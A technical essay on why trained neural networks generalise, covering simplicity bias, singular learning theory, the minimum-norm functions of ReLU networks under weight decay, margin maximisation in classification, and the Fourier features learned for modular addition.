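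The effect of the training data is easy to estimate. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.25 and m = 64, this is 10⁻⁸. The paper multiplied the measured prior over complexity by these probabilities and reproduced the main trends in the complexity of SGD-trained networks. This supports the Bayesian account in a setting where researchers can change the prior.

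But larger random weights also start training at a larger norm, so this experiment can't separate volume from norm. ReLU networks without bias terms are more informative, because multiplying all their weights by a positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the scale of the random weights doesn't affect the volume of a labelling. Yet larger starting weights delayed grokking in the ReLU network that Lyu and colleagues trained on modular addition. The falling norm can explain the late rise in test accuracy, but volumes can't, because they don't change during training.

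### Why large volume and simplicity are not the same

A general result from algorithmic information theory links volume to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. For any map from weights to functions that itself has a short description,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1)),

where K(f) now stands for the Kolmogorov complexity and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. The reason is that a program can generate the list of functions with their probabilities and then use a code that gives likely functions short names. A function with probability 1/1,000 needs a name of about 10 bits, in addition to the description of the network and the code.

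The bound implies that every function with a large volume is simple, but it does not imply the converse. Mingard and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that the bound also holds for a network that computes all functions with equal probability, and so has no bias towards simplicity. To learn any simple rule from little data, a network would also need every simple function to have a large volume.

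The experiments don't fill this gap, because their measures of complexity are only rough substitutes for program length. Lempel-Ziv complexity detects repetition, so it is almost as high for the first million binary digits of π as for a random string, although a short program prints those digits. Changing the programming language can also change Kolmogorov complexity by up to a constant, and for 128-bit strings that constant can be as large as the differences under study. For MNIST, both papers use the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a differently labelled point close by. This measures how much of the data lies near a decision boundary, but a short program can produce a very intricate boundary.

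Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports a pattern that doesn't depend on a choice of complexity measure. If functions are ranked from most to least probable, their probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank across many architectures and datasets, a relationship known as Zipf's law. This fits the case a = 1, since about 2^K functions have complexity up to K. But the law describes only how quickly the probabilities fall, so it doesn't establish whether the most probable functions are simple.

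### A network where both quantities are computable

The same thesis describes a small network in which norm and volume are both easy to calculate. It has n binary inputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs, and its first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Fixed biases make each hidden unit test a condition such as "x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0". The network outputs 1 if at least one condition holds or, with the output sign reversed, if none does. The smallest number of non-zero first-layer weights needed to compute a function is therefore the length of its shortest logical formula of this type.

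In a network with seven inputs and 128 hidden units, the function "output x₁" needs one non-zero first-layer weight, while "output 1 only if all seven inputs are 1" needs seven. The norm criterion therefore favours "output x₁".

Volume gives the opposite ranking. To compute x₁, practically every hidden unit has to test x₁ for the same value. Each does so with probability about 1/3, so the total probability is about 10⁻⁶¹, far below the 3 × 10⁻³⁹ that each function would have if all were equally likely. With the output sign reversed, the network computes the second function if every condition fails when all the inputs are 1 and at least one condition holds for every other input. Random weights achieve this with probability about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

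Almost all of this volume comes from networks with hundreds of non-zero weights, which are very different from the seven-weight solution. Under Mingard's scaling laws, the gap widens with n, because the negative logarithm of the probability grows like 2ⁿ for "output x₁" and at most like (4/3)ⁿ for the other function.

Mingard also trained this network with a sampling algorithm, with and without a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. The targets included parity functions, which output whether the number of 1s among the first k inputs is odd. The penalty improved test accuracy for k up to 4. For k = 4, the trained network implemented the shortest formula exactly, with eight conditions of four inputs each. For k = 6 and k = 7, the sampler without the penalty never did better than chance. A short program can compute the parity of seven inputs, but both criteria disfavour this function because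 in this network it needs 448 non-zero first-layer weights and has a tiny volume.

According to the thesis, a penalty of strength λ multiplies the posterior probability of a function by about exp(−λK), where K is the length of its shortest formula. This assumes that the smallest network for each function contributes more probability than all the larger ones combined, which is only true if λ is large. At the stated λ = 0.01, the penalty would reduce the expected share of non-zero weights in a random network only from 66.7% to 66.4%. The large drop in norm that Mingard reports suggests that the penalty was effectively much stronger, or that the sampler was still far from equilibrium. The experiments are still good evidence that a norm penalty can change which functions a network learns, beyond what volume alone favours.

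### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures volume in the neighbourhood of a minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the lowest value by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^ℓ (ln(1/ε))^(k−1),

where C is a constant, ℓ is called the learning coefficient and k is a whole number. At an ordinary minimum with d weights, where the loss rises quadratically in every direction, ℓ is d/2. Flat directions lower it, and so do places where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic. A smaller ℓ means that more volume remains as ε shrinks.

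With n training examples, the posterior gives most of its weight to settings whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight is then roughly

nF + ℓ ln n,

where F is the lowest average loss in the region, measured as a negative log probability per example. If two regions fit 10,000 examples equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 1, the posterior favours the one with the smaller coefficient by a factor of about 10,000. This describes a preference for degenerate regions of weight space, and many people read it as a form of Occam's razor.

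In the model f(x) = uvx, the learning coefficient is ½ for every slope. But at slope zero, the zero-loss set is two crossing lines, and k is 2 instead of 1. The larger k adds a logarithm, the same one that makes K₀ infinite at slope zero.

The difference is larger for the model f(x) = θ³x, where ℓ is 1/6 at slope zero and ½ at every other slope. Suppose the only training input is x = 1, with target y and squared loss ½(θ³ − y)². The values of θ with loss below one millionth form an interval of length 0.22 when y = 0 and 0.0009 when y = 1.

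The main criticism is that a small learning coefficient doesn't by itself imply a simple function. If we change the model to f(x) = g(x) + θ³x, where g is any fixed function, the mathematics of the theory stays the same, but the wide region now corresponds to g, however complicated g is. Whether the degenerate regions contain simple functions depends on the architecture and the prior, and the theory takes both as given.

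The usual reply is that such models are contrived. In ordinary networks, degenerate regions often occur where some hidden units have no effect or duplicate one another, so a smaller network could compute the same function. Small learning coefficients therefore plausibly correlate with simplicity in practice. Critics of the theory can accept this and still argue that the correlation needs separate evidence for each architecture.

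The theory describes a Bayesian posterior, but gradient flow has no noise to explore a region's volume, so applying the theory to the flow requires a further assumption. Without weight decay, volume can affect the outcome only through the share of random starting points that lead to each solution. With very weak decay, the flow drifts along the zero-loss set in the direction that lowers the weight norm, regardless of how much volume surrounds each point.

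## Which functions have the smallest weights in a network with one hidden layer?

Very weak decay moves a network towards smaller weights, so its long-run effect depends on which functions small weights can compute. Theorists have worked this out exactly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When the network has a single input, the smallest sum of squared weights needed to compute a function depends mainly on how much the function's slope changes, so weight decay penalises bends that the data do not require.

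### From squared weights to products

Take a network with one input x and m hidden units, or neurons:

f(x) = c + Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ).

Neuron j has input weight wⱼ, bias bⱼ and output weight aⱼ, and the output bias is c. We assume for now that the decay acts on aⱼ and wⱼ but not on the biases, as in many practical set-ups.

Multiplying wⱼ and bⱼ by a positive number and dividing aⱼ by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The product |aⱼ||wⱼ| also stays the same, but the sum of squares changes. Since (|a| − |w|)² is never negative,

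½(a² + w²) ≥ |a||w|,

with equality when |a| = |w|. For example, a neuron with a = 8 and w = 0.5 has ½(a² + w²) = 32.1. Rescaling it to a = w = 2 gives the same output and lowers this to 4, which is the product.

In a network with the smallest possible norm, every neuron is balanced in this way, so the penalty (λ/2) Σⱼ (aⱼ² + wⱼ²) equals λ Σⱼ |aⱼ||wⱼ|. Savarese, Evron and colleagues build on this step in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) and credit it to a 2014 paper by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro.

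Gradient flow also balances each neuron's input and output weights. If the decay acts on the biases too, a neuron's imbalance is a² − w² − b². The loss gradient leaves this imbalance unchanged, and the decay shrinks it in proportion to exp(−2λt). At λ = 0.001, it halves every 347 time units.

### The cost of a function with one input

A neuron's output bends only at x = −b/w, where its slope changes by a|w| for either sign of w. The output is flat to the left of this point and sloped to the right if w is positive, and the reverse if w is negative.

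The sum Σ|aⱼ||wⱼ| is therefore at least the total size of the slope changes in f. It exceeds this total only if the slope changes from neurons with a kink at the same point partly cancel. For a smooth function, the total is ∫|f″(x)| dx. We can use the same notation for a function with kinks if the integral counts the full slope change at each one.

The slopes at the two ends give a second lower bound on Σ|aⱼ||wⱼ|. Far to the right, only neurons with positive wⱼ are active, and the slope is the sum of their aⱼ|wⱼ|. Far to the left, only neurons with negative wⱼ are active, and the slope is minus the sum of their aⱼ|wⱼ|. Therefore Σ|aⱼ||wⱼ| is at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|.

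Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of these bounds is exactly the representation cost:

R(f) = max(∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|).

Below, as in papers on this topic, the cost of a function is half the smallest sum of squared weights that produces it. The network can reach the bound by splitting each slope change between a left-facing and a right-facing neuron with the same kink. The split doesn't affect the cost, but it tilts the whole function. Varying the splits gives any value of f′(−∞) + f′(+∞) between −∫|f″| and ∫|f″|. If the value for f is outside this range, the network has to add a straight line, which adds twice its slope to the cost because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

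R(f) is therefore 1 for max(0, x) and 2 for both |x| and x, even though x has no bends. Approximating a smooth function more closely takes more neurons, but the norm stays bounded as long as R(f) is finite.

### Two small data sets

Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The function with slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 0 afterwards fits them with a single neuron and weights of total size 1. A function that also passes through (0.5, 1) has to start with slope 2, so its weights have total size 2. No function that fits the points can have weights of total size below 1, because the average slope is 1 between the first two points and 0 between the last two. The first function is the only one that reaches this minimum.

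More than one function fits the four points (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3) with the smallest possible weights. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives slopes of 2, 1 and 0. The slope changes by 1 at each of the two kinks, so the total change in slope is 2. Extending the first and last of these lines until they meet at (1.5, 3) also fits all four points, with one kink where the slope changes by 2, so the total is the same.

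Any function whose slope falls from 2 to 0 between x = 1 and x = 2, without rising anywhere in between, has the same sum of squared weights, as long as it passes through (2, 3). One example follows a parabola there, which requires infinitely many kinks. At x = 1.5, the predictions of these functions range from 2.5 to 3.

Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the points with straight lines always gives one of the functions with the smallest weight penalty, if the slopes beyond the first and last points are chosen well. For the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), a ReLU that follows the line through both points and is flat further to the left has a penalty of 1, half that of the full straight line. A function with slope 1 between the points and slope ½ outside them also has a penalty of 1. Minimizing the penalty therefore does little to determine predictions outside the range of the data.

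Trained networks showed the same ambiguity. Savarese and colleagues fitted 10 points with networks of 20 and 100 neurons and a weak penalty of λ = 0.00001. Both networks reached the smallest possible cost, 4.35, but learned visibly different functions. Once a network reaches the minimum, the penalty no longer moves it from one such function to another, so the function it learns depends on the starting weights and the path of training.

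### Decay on the biases

Gradient flow with decay on every parameter shrinks the biases too, and this breaks the tie. The balancing inequality becomes

½(a² + w² + b²) ≥ |a|√(w² + b²) = |a||w|√(1 + τ²),

where τ = −b/w is the position of the kink. The same slope change now costs more the further it is from x = 0. In *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, Boursier and Flammarion (2023) prove that the cost of a function is then

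∫√(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

The formula assumes that the network can also add a straight line without penalty, through a skip connection (a direct link from input to output). Without this connection, the penalty has another term for the straight-line part of the function.

| Function through the four points | Prediction at x = 1.5 | Cost without decay on biases | Cost with decay on biases |
|---|---|---|---|
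| Kinks at 1 and 2 | 2.50 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Parabola between 1 and 2 | 2.75 | 2 | 3.620 |
| One kink at 1.5 | 3.00 | 2 | 3.606 |

The single kink now has the smallest penalty. Represent a kink of size s at position τ by the vector (s, −sτ), whose length is its penalty. The kinks at 1 and 2 have size −1, so their vectors are (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), with lengths 1.414 and 2.236. If two kinks lie between the same neighbouring data points, replacing them with one kink whose vector is their sum leaves the fit unchanged. Here the sum is (−2, 3), with length 3.606, compared with a total of 3.650 for the separate kinks. By the triangle inequality, merging kinks at different positions always reduces the penalty. Without decay on the biases, only the first component counts, so merging two kinks of the same sign does not change the penalty.

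Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the norm includes the biases, the function that fits the data with the smallest norm is unique and has at most n − 1 kinks for n data points. They also trained networks with 200 neurons and λ = 0.001. With decay on the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Without it, the kinks were spread out and the function was almost smooth in places. The proof assumes a skip connection with no penalty on its weights, but these networks had none, so the effect does not seem to depend on that assumption. With small starting weights, both versions gave functions with few kinks, which Boursier and Flammarion attribute to an implicit bias of training that also limits the size of the bias terms.

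The preference for fewer kinks can be extremely weak. Moving the four points 10 units to the right raises the weight penalty to 23.0868 for the one-kink function and 23.0870 for the two-kink function. The difference shrinks from 0.044 to less than 0.0002 because √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line far from zero. Centring the inputs around zero therefore matters if weight decay is to select the sparser function.

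### Small weights do not always mean few neurons

Kinks can be merged only if they lie between the same two neighbouring data points. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the function with the smallest weights has the fewest possible kinks if the data contain no run of six or more points along which the straight-line interpolation keeps bending in the same direction. They also show that with six such points, the function can have more kinks than necessary.

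The function with the smallest weights can have more kinks than the data require. Take six points on the parabola y = x², at x = −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The function with the fewest kinks that fits them has slope −4 up to x = −1, slope 0 up to x = 1 and slope 4 afterwards. Its two kinks give a weight penalty of 8√2, or 11.31. A function with a kink of size 3.2 at zero and kinks of size 2.4 at −4/3 and 4/3 also fits all six points, but its penalty is only 11.20. The penalty is lower despite the extra kink because that kink is at zero, where a slope change of a given size adds the least.

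At x = 0, the first function equals 0.25 and the second −0.55. The parabola is 0 there, so in this case the function with more neurons and smaller weights is less accurate. With longer runs of points, the function with the smallest weights can have many more kinks than necessary. Boursier and Flammarion report that for random data with 35 points in a convex region, this function seldom had the fewest kinks. It could apparently have close to 34, when 17 are enough.

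They also say that the benefit of sparsity for predictions is still unclear, since most known guarantees about test error depend on the size of the weights, not the number of neurons.

### Several inputs

With several inputs, each neuron has a vector of input weights w, and its output bends along a line, plane or hyperplane. The balancing inequality still holds, with the length ‖w‖ in place of |w|. If the biases are not penalized and no two neurons bend along the same hyperplane, the smallest penalty for the function a finite network computes is Σ|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, again assuming an unpenalized linear term.

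Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) extend this to general functions in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*. They use the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans. For a direction v and an offset b, the transform A(v, b) is the integral of f over the hyperplane v·x = b. If the number of inputs d is odd and f is smooth enough and has finite integrals, the cost is

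R(f) = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) ∫∫ |∂^(d+1)A(v, b)/∂b^(d+1)| db dv.

The inner integral runs over all offsets and the outer one over all directions. For d = 1, the formula reduces to ∫|f″|. For d = 3, it involves the fourth derivative of A with respect to the offset. Ongie and colleagues give a more general definition that covers even values of d and functions with kinks.

Local bumps require large weights. With three inputs, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², set to zero outside the unit ball, has height 1, and the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, is about 46. Shrinking the bump's radius to 0.1 without changing its height multiplies this minimum by ten. For a single ReLU of slope 1, the minimum is 1, however many inputs there are. Small weights therefore favour functions that vary along a few directions over functions with isolated peaks. A network that fitted each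 training point with its own narrow spike would need very large weights.

Some simple-looking functions can't be approximated arbitrarily well without letting the weights grow without bound. The pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has only a few flat faces, but its edges have finite length, while a neuron's fold continues forever. Ongie and colleagues prove that networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights cannot approximate the pyramid arbitrarily well, even with an unlimited number of neurons. A network with two hidden layers can compute it exactly.

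If the linear term is also penalized, the minimum penalty is harder to calculate. For |x₁| + x₂ it is 4, the sum of 2 for |x₁| and 2 for x₂. With one input, the minimum for |x| + x is only 2, because the function equals 2 max(0, x) and the neuron that makes the kink also produces the slope. This reduction isn't possible when the kink and the slope lie in different directions.

### How many neurons are enough?

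A finite data set never requires infinitely many neurons, although the theory allows them. In *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, Parhi and Nowak (2020) prove that with N data points and d input variables, some function that minimises the penalised loss needs at most N − d − 1 neurons, plus an unpenalised linear term and constant. Their penalty excludes the biases, and the theorem requires that the input points do not all lie on one hyperplane.

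For 1,000 examples with 20 inputs each, 979 neurons are enough. In the example with four points and one input, the bound is two neurons, and one of the functions with the smallest weights needs only one. Making the network wider than the bound doesn't lower the minimum of the penalised loss, although it can make the minimum easier to reach.

The theorem guarantees a solution with few neurons, but others can have many more, as the parabola between x = 1 and x = 2 shows. A trained network can have many non-zero neurons even if it computes a function with few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion point out that these neurons then line up in a few directions, so a much smaller network could compute the same function.

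### Kinks or smooth curves

In the kernel regime, a network with the same architecture learns smooth functions. With one input and a suitable initialisation, these are cubic splines. For the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1), the natural cubic spline rises to 1.09 at x = 1.5, while the function with the smallest weights stays at 1. The slope of the spline changes by 1.5 in total, while the slope of the function with the smallest weights changes by 1, at a single kink.

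The difference comes from how the two criteria add up the neurons' contributions. Suppose the function's slope must change by a total of 1. One neuron can provide the whole change, or 100 neurons with nearby kinks can each provide 0.01. The sum of absolute values is 1 in both cases, but the sum of squares is 1 for the single neuron and 0.01 for the group.

In the kernel regime, the penalty is a sum of squares, so it is smaller when a group of neurons shares a bend than when one neuron makes the whole bend. When both layers can adapt, each neuron adds |a||w| to the penalty, where w is its input weight and a is its output weight. Spreading the bend across several neurons then doesn't reduce the penalty, and increases it if weight decay also applies to the biases.

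The same contrast exists with several input variables. Jin and Montúfar show that the kernel regime penalises the square of the Radon quantity whose absolute value appears in the formula above. For a suitable initialisation, training changes the function by a weighted sum of ‖x − xⱼ‖³ over the training inputs xⱼ, plus a linear function. This solution consists of smooth, round pieces centred on the training points, whereas Parhi and Nowak's consists of folds along a limited number of hyperplanes.

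No choice of kernel can remove this difference. The squared norm of any kernel obeys the parallelogram law,

‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖².

Ongie and colleagues test the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖², on two ReLUs that each have norm 1 and bend along different lines. Their sum and their difference both have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

### Does gradient flow reach the smallest weights?

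All these results describe the global minimum of the penalised loss, or the function that fits the data with the smallest weights. The main guarantee that gradient flow reaches such a minimum is for infinitely wide networks. In a 2018 paper separate from their work on lazy training, Chizat and Bach proved that if the starting neurons cover every direction of input weights and biases, and the flow converges, then it converges to a global minimum. The theorem also assumes some technical regularity, and it gives no bound on the width or training time that a finite network would need.

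A network with one neuron shows why the starting neurons matter. Let f(x) = a max(0, wx), with the single training example x = 1, y = 1 and a start at a = −1, w = 1. The output is too low, so gradient descent raises a and, because a is negative, lowers w. Both weights shrink to zero together, with or without decay, so the network ends at f = 0, although a = w = 1 would fit the example exactly. If the network also has a second neuron that starts at a = w = 0.1, that neuron grows and fits the example.

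Extra neurons can also open a path to smaller weights. In the example with six points on a parabola, only one function with two kinks fits the data, so a network with exactly two neurons and an unpenalized straight line can't improve on it. With a third neuron, a kink at zero can grow from size 0 to 3.2 while the other kinks move from ±1 to ±4/3. The function fits all six points throughout, and the penalty on its weights falls steadily from 11.31 to 11.20. Training needs a suitable neuron to follow this path, but weight decay shrinks neurons that do nothing to reduce the loss.

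For ReLU networks of ordinary width, no general theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches the global minimum. The experiments of Savarese and colleagues are encouraging because even a network with 20 neurons reached the smallest possible cost. The earlier experiment with 10 training points also ended at a function with few kinks. But these experiments used a single input and more neurons than data points.

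Without weight decay, there is even less reason to expect regression to find the smallest weights. Boursier and Flammarion discuss examples by Vardi and Shamir (2021) and by Chistikov, Englert and Lazic (2023) in which gradient flow on its own favours a function with fewer neurons over the one with the smallest norm. Adding very weak decay afterwards would lower the norm only if a path along which the norm decreases leads away from that function within the zero-loss set.

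## What does weight decay select in classification?

In regression, very weak decay selects among weight settings that fit the data exactly. The usual classification losses have no such settings. With labels y = ±1, the network predicts the sign of f(θ; x), and the logistic loss is

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ))).

Each term of the loss shrinks as yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) grows but never reaches zero. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) points out that, for linear models, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but no finite weights attain it. The two-phase theorem of Boursier and colleagues therefore excludes this case.

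Without decay, the weights grow forever. With decay, they settle at a finite size, which increases as λ shrinks. Scaling the weights doesn't change the predicted classes, which depend only on the direction of the weight vector.

### Why weak decay maximises the margin

For a homogeneous network of degree L, the normalised margin is

γ(θ) = minᵢ yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) / ‖θ‖^L.

The normalised margin measures how confidently the network classifies its worst training example, after correcting for the size of the weights. Let γ* be the largest normalised margin that any weights achieve. Wei and colleagues prove that if γ* is positive, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of F(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² tends to γ* as λ goes to zero.

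A short argument shows why. Let ρ be the norm of the minimiser and γ its normalised margin. Compare it with weights of the same norm that point in the best direction. Both have the same penalty, so the minimiser must have the lower loss, or an equal one. Its worst example alone contributes at least exp(−ρ^L γ)/(2n) to the loss, if the network classifies that example correctly. The loss of the other weights is at most exp(−ρ^L γ*). Therefore

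γ ≥ γ* − ln(2n)/ρ^L.

As λ goes to zero, the penalty no longer prevents the loss from approaching zero, so ρ grows without bound and the gap closes.

The gap closes slowly as λ shrinks, because ρ^L grows only like ln(1/λ)/γ*. For 1,000 examples, the inequality guarantees less than 20% of the maximum margin at λ = 10⁻⁴ and about 59% at λ = 10⁻⁸. The true margin may be much larger, but weight decay may have to be far smaller here than in regression to count as "very small".

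Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to minimising ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example, so weak decay again favours functions with a low representation cost. Here, though, the function only has to be at least 1 at training inputs labelled 1 and at most −1 at those labelled −1.

### The same two weights as a classifier

For the model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with the single training example x = (1, 1), now labeled +1, the maximum-margin direction has equal weights. If training again starts at (2, 0), the flow without decay keeps the difference between the weights at 2, as in regression. But their sum now grows without limit, so the difference shrinks relative to the sum, and the direction of the weights converges to that of (1, 1).

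In this example the flow finds the maximum-margin direction even without decay. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent does the same for every linear classifier when a linear function can separate the training classes. They also show that convergence is very slow, so continuing to train long after the training error has reached zero can help.

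The maximum-margin classifier assigns the new input (1, −1.1) to class −1. Without decay, the flow assigns it to class +1 until the sum of the weights reaches 42, which takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ units of time because the sum grows like ln(2t). With λ = 0.001, the sum settles near 5.8 while the difference shrinks like exp(−λt), and the prediction changes to −1 at about time 2,000. The limit is the same with and without decay, but training gets near it in a realistic time only with decay.

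### Deeper networks without decay

Lyu and Li (2019) extend the result without decay to homogeneous networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. They assume that the training loss at some point falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. For the exponential loss, with S = Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ)), this version is

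ln(1/S)/‖θ‖^L.

The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens the weight vector and a part that turns it. By Euler's relation, lengthening alone raises ln(1/S) by at least the same proportion as ‖θ‖^L. Turning lowers the loss further, so it can only raise the ratio of ln(1/S) to ‖θ‖^L. Because this ratio is bounded, the turning must eventually die down.

Lyu and Li show that any direction the weights approach is the direction of a KKT point for minimising ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1. This is weaker than the theorem of Wei and colleagues, which concerns the global minimum, but it describes where the flow goes.

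The norm of the weights grows only like (ln t)^(1/L), so progress is slow here too. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012 in as many epochs. By then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

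### A KKT point that nearby weights can beat

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) show in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* that the KKT point need not even be a local optimum. Their example is a network of two ReLUs without biases, trained on two inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both of class +1. At the start, the first neuron is active on both inputs and has a positive output weight, while the second is inactive on both, so it receives no gradient and never changes.

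The first neuron has to produce the output for both inputs, which point in nearly opposite directions. Its input weights turn towards (0, 1), along which each input has a component of only ¼. To output 1 on both inputs, the network then needs a squared norm of 8. If each neuron instead produced the output for one input, a squared norm of 3.88 would be enough.

Small changes are enough to reduce the norm. If the first neuron turns slightly towards one input, it can shrink, and a small second neuron can make up the difference on the other input. The flow cannot make these changes, because the second neuron is inactive on both inputs. Weight decay shrinks the second neuron without turning it, so it stays inactive.

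Standard random initialisation produces such a start with a fixed positive probability, and the result still holds if the inputs change slightly. The loss of efficiency can also be much larger. If we replace ¼ by 0.01, the flow's solution has a squared norm of 200, while the best one has about 4.

Vardi and colleagues prove that fully connected linear networks of any depth reach the global optimum. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the KKT point is a local optimum if every hidden neuron receives a non-zero input on every training example, but it may not be the global optimum.

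### What enough neurons can achieve

The counterexample relies on having too few neurons to cover the useful directions. Chizat and Bach (2020) study the opposite case in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, where the hidden layer is infinitely wide and the starting neurons cover every direction. They prove that if the flow without decay converges in direction, it converges to the global maximum margin. The norm that defines this margin is the representation cost of a network with one hidden layer, with the biases included.

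Whether the flow converges is an open question, and the theorem gives no estimate of the training time. Its main version requires a smooth activation such as the squared ReLU. Chizat and Bach prove only a partial result for ordinary ReLUs, under a stronger assumption.

If only the output layer is trained, the flow instead maximises the margin for an RKHS norm, which gives the same classifier as a support vector machine with the corresponding kernel. In Chizat and Bach's experiments with 1,000 ReLUs and two inputs, training both layers gave class boundaries made of straight pieces, while training only the output layer gave smooth curves. When they added inputs that carried no information about the class, networks with both layers trained had lower test error.

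In another run, both layers started with very large random weights. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the NTK and later moved to the one for the representation cost. So in classification, a network can leave the kernel solution without weight decay.

The difference between the two kinds of margin also explains the earlier result of Wei and colleagues that a regularised network needs far fewer examples than any method based on the NTK. In their task, the first two of d inputs are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for class +1 and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for class −1. The other d − 2 inputs are random signs. Four ReLUs can compute |x₁| − |x₂|, which classifies every example correctly with a squared norm of 8 and a normalised margin of 1/8, however many irrelevant inputs there are. This gives a test error bound of order √(d/n). Methods based on the NTK fit the data using features that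 point in all directions and cannot concentrate on the four useful ones.

Wei and colleagues also trained networks with and without decay on 200 examples, each with 20 inputs and a label from a smaller network. Training error reached zero within 50 steps in both cases. After 20,000 steps, the networks with decay had larger margins and higher test accuracy, which fits the theory.

### Modular addition: a prediction about features

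For most tasks, nobody can write down the maximum-margin network, but Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) write it down for modular addition in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The task is to compute the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. With p = 71, 50 + 40 gives 19. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so the input contains no information that 5 comes after 4.

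The network has one hidden layer with squaring as its activation. It gives each possible answer c the score

f(a, b)[c] = Σⱼ (uⱼ(a) + vⱼ(b))² wⱼ(c),

where uⱼ, vⱼ and wⱼ are neuron j's weights for the first number, the second number and the answer. The margin on an example is now the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong one.

Many networks can solve this task. For example, two neurons can memorise the answer for one pair of numbers without affecting any other pair. This takes 2p² neurons, or 10,082 for p = 71. Morwani and colleagues prove that the network with the largest margin looks very different. In every neuron, all three sets of weights are cosine waves of the same frequency k:

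u(a) ∝ cos(2πka/p + α), v(b) ∝ cos(2πkb/p + β), w(c) ∝ cos(2πkc/p + α + β).

Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears in at least one neuron. The theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 280 for p = 71.

### Why one frequency per neuron, and why all frequencies

The proof first averages the margin over all pairs (a, b) and all wrong answers. Of the terms in the square, only 2u(a)v(b) can contribute, because the others depend on a alone or b alone and average out. What remains is a measure of how well the product u(a)v(b) matches w(a + b). The Fourier transform, which writes each set of weights as a sum of waves, turns this measure into

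(2/((p − 1)p²)) Σ û(k) v̂(k) ŵ(−k),

where û(k) is the strength of frequency k in u and the sum runs over all non-zero k.

Each term is a product of three strengths, while the squared norm is the sum of their squares. If a neuron of fixed norm divides its strength equally between two frequencies, each product is 35% of what it would be with a single frequency, and the two add up to 71%. So the best neurons use one frequency, and all frequencies do equally well on average.

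However, the margin depends on the worst case, so maximizing it requires many frequencies. With suitable phases, the neurons of frequency k together give answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). For p = 71 and k = 1, this is 1 for the right answer and 0.996 for its neighbours. If we average over all 35 frequencies, the right answer still scores 1, but each wrong answer scores −0.014 because its cosines mostly cancel. Every wrong answer is then equally far below the right one, so the worst case equals the average and no network can do better.

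For p = 71, the maximum margin is about six times the memorising network's margin, if we scale that network's neurons as well as possible.

### How closely trained networks match

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71 for 40,000 steps of gradient descent. The margin of the squaring network approached the theoretical maximum. In almost every neuron, one frequency accounted for practically all the strength of the input weights, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies.

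The match is unusually precise, but the theorem and the experiment both use a penalty based on the cube of each neuron's norm, not ordinary weight decay. A squaring neuron's contribution also scales with the cube of its norm, so spreading the same output over more neurons leaves this penalty unchanged but increases the usual sum of squares. With eight neurons of equal norm per frequency and p = 71, a network that uses only frequencies 1, 4 and 17 has a normalised margin about 6% larger under the usual norm than one that uses all 35. The claim that every frequency appears therefore need not hold under ordinary weight decay.

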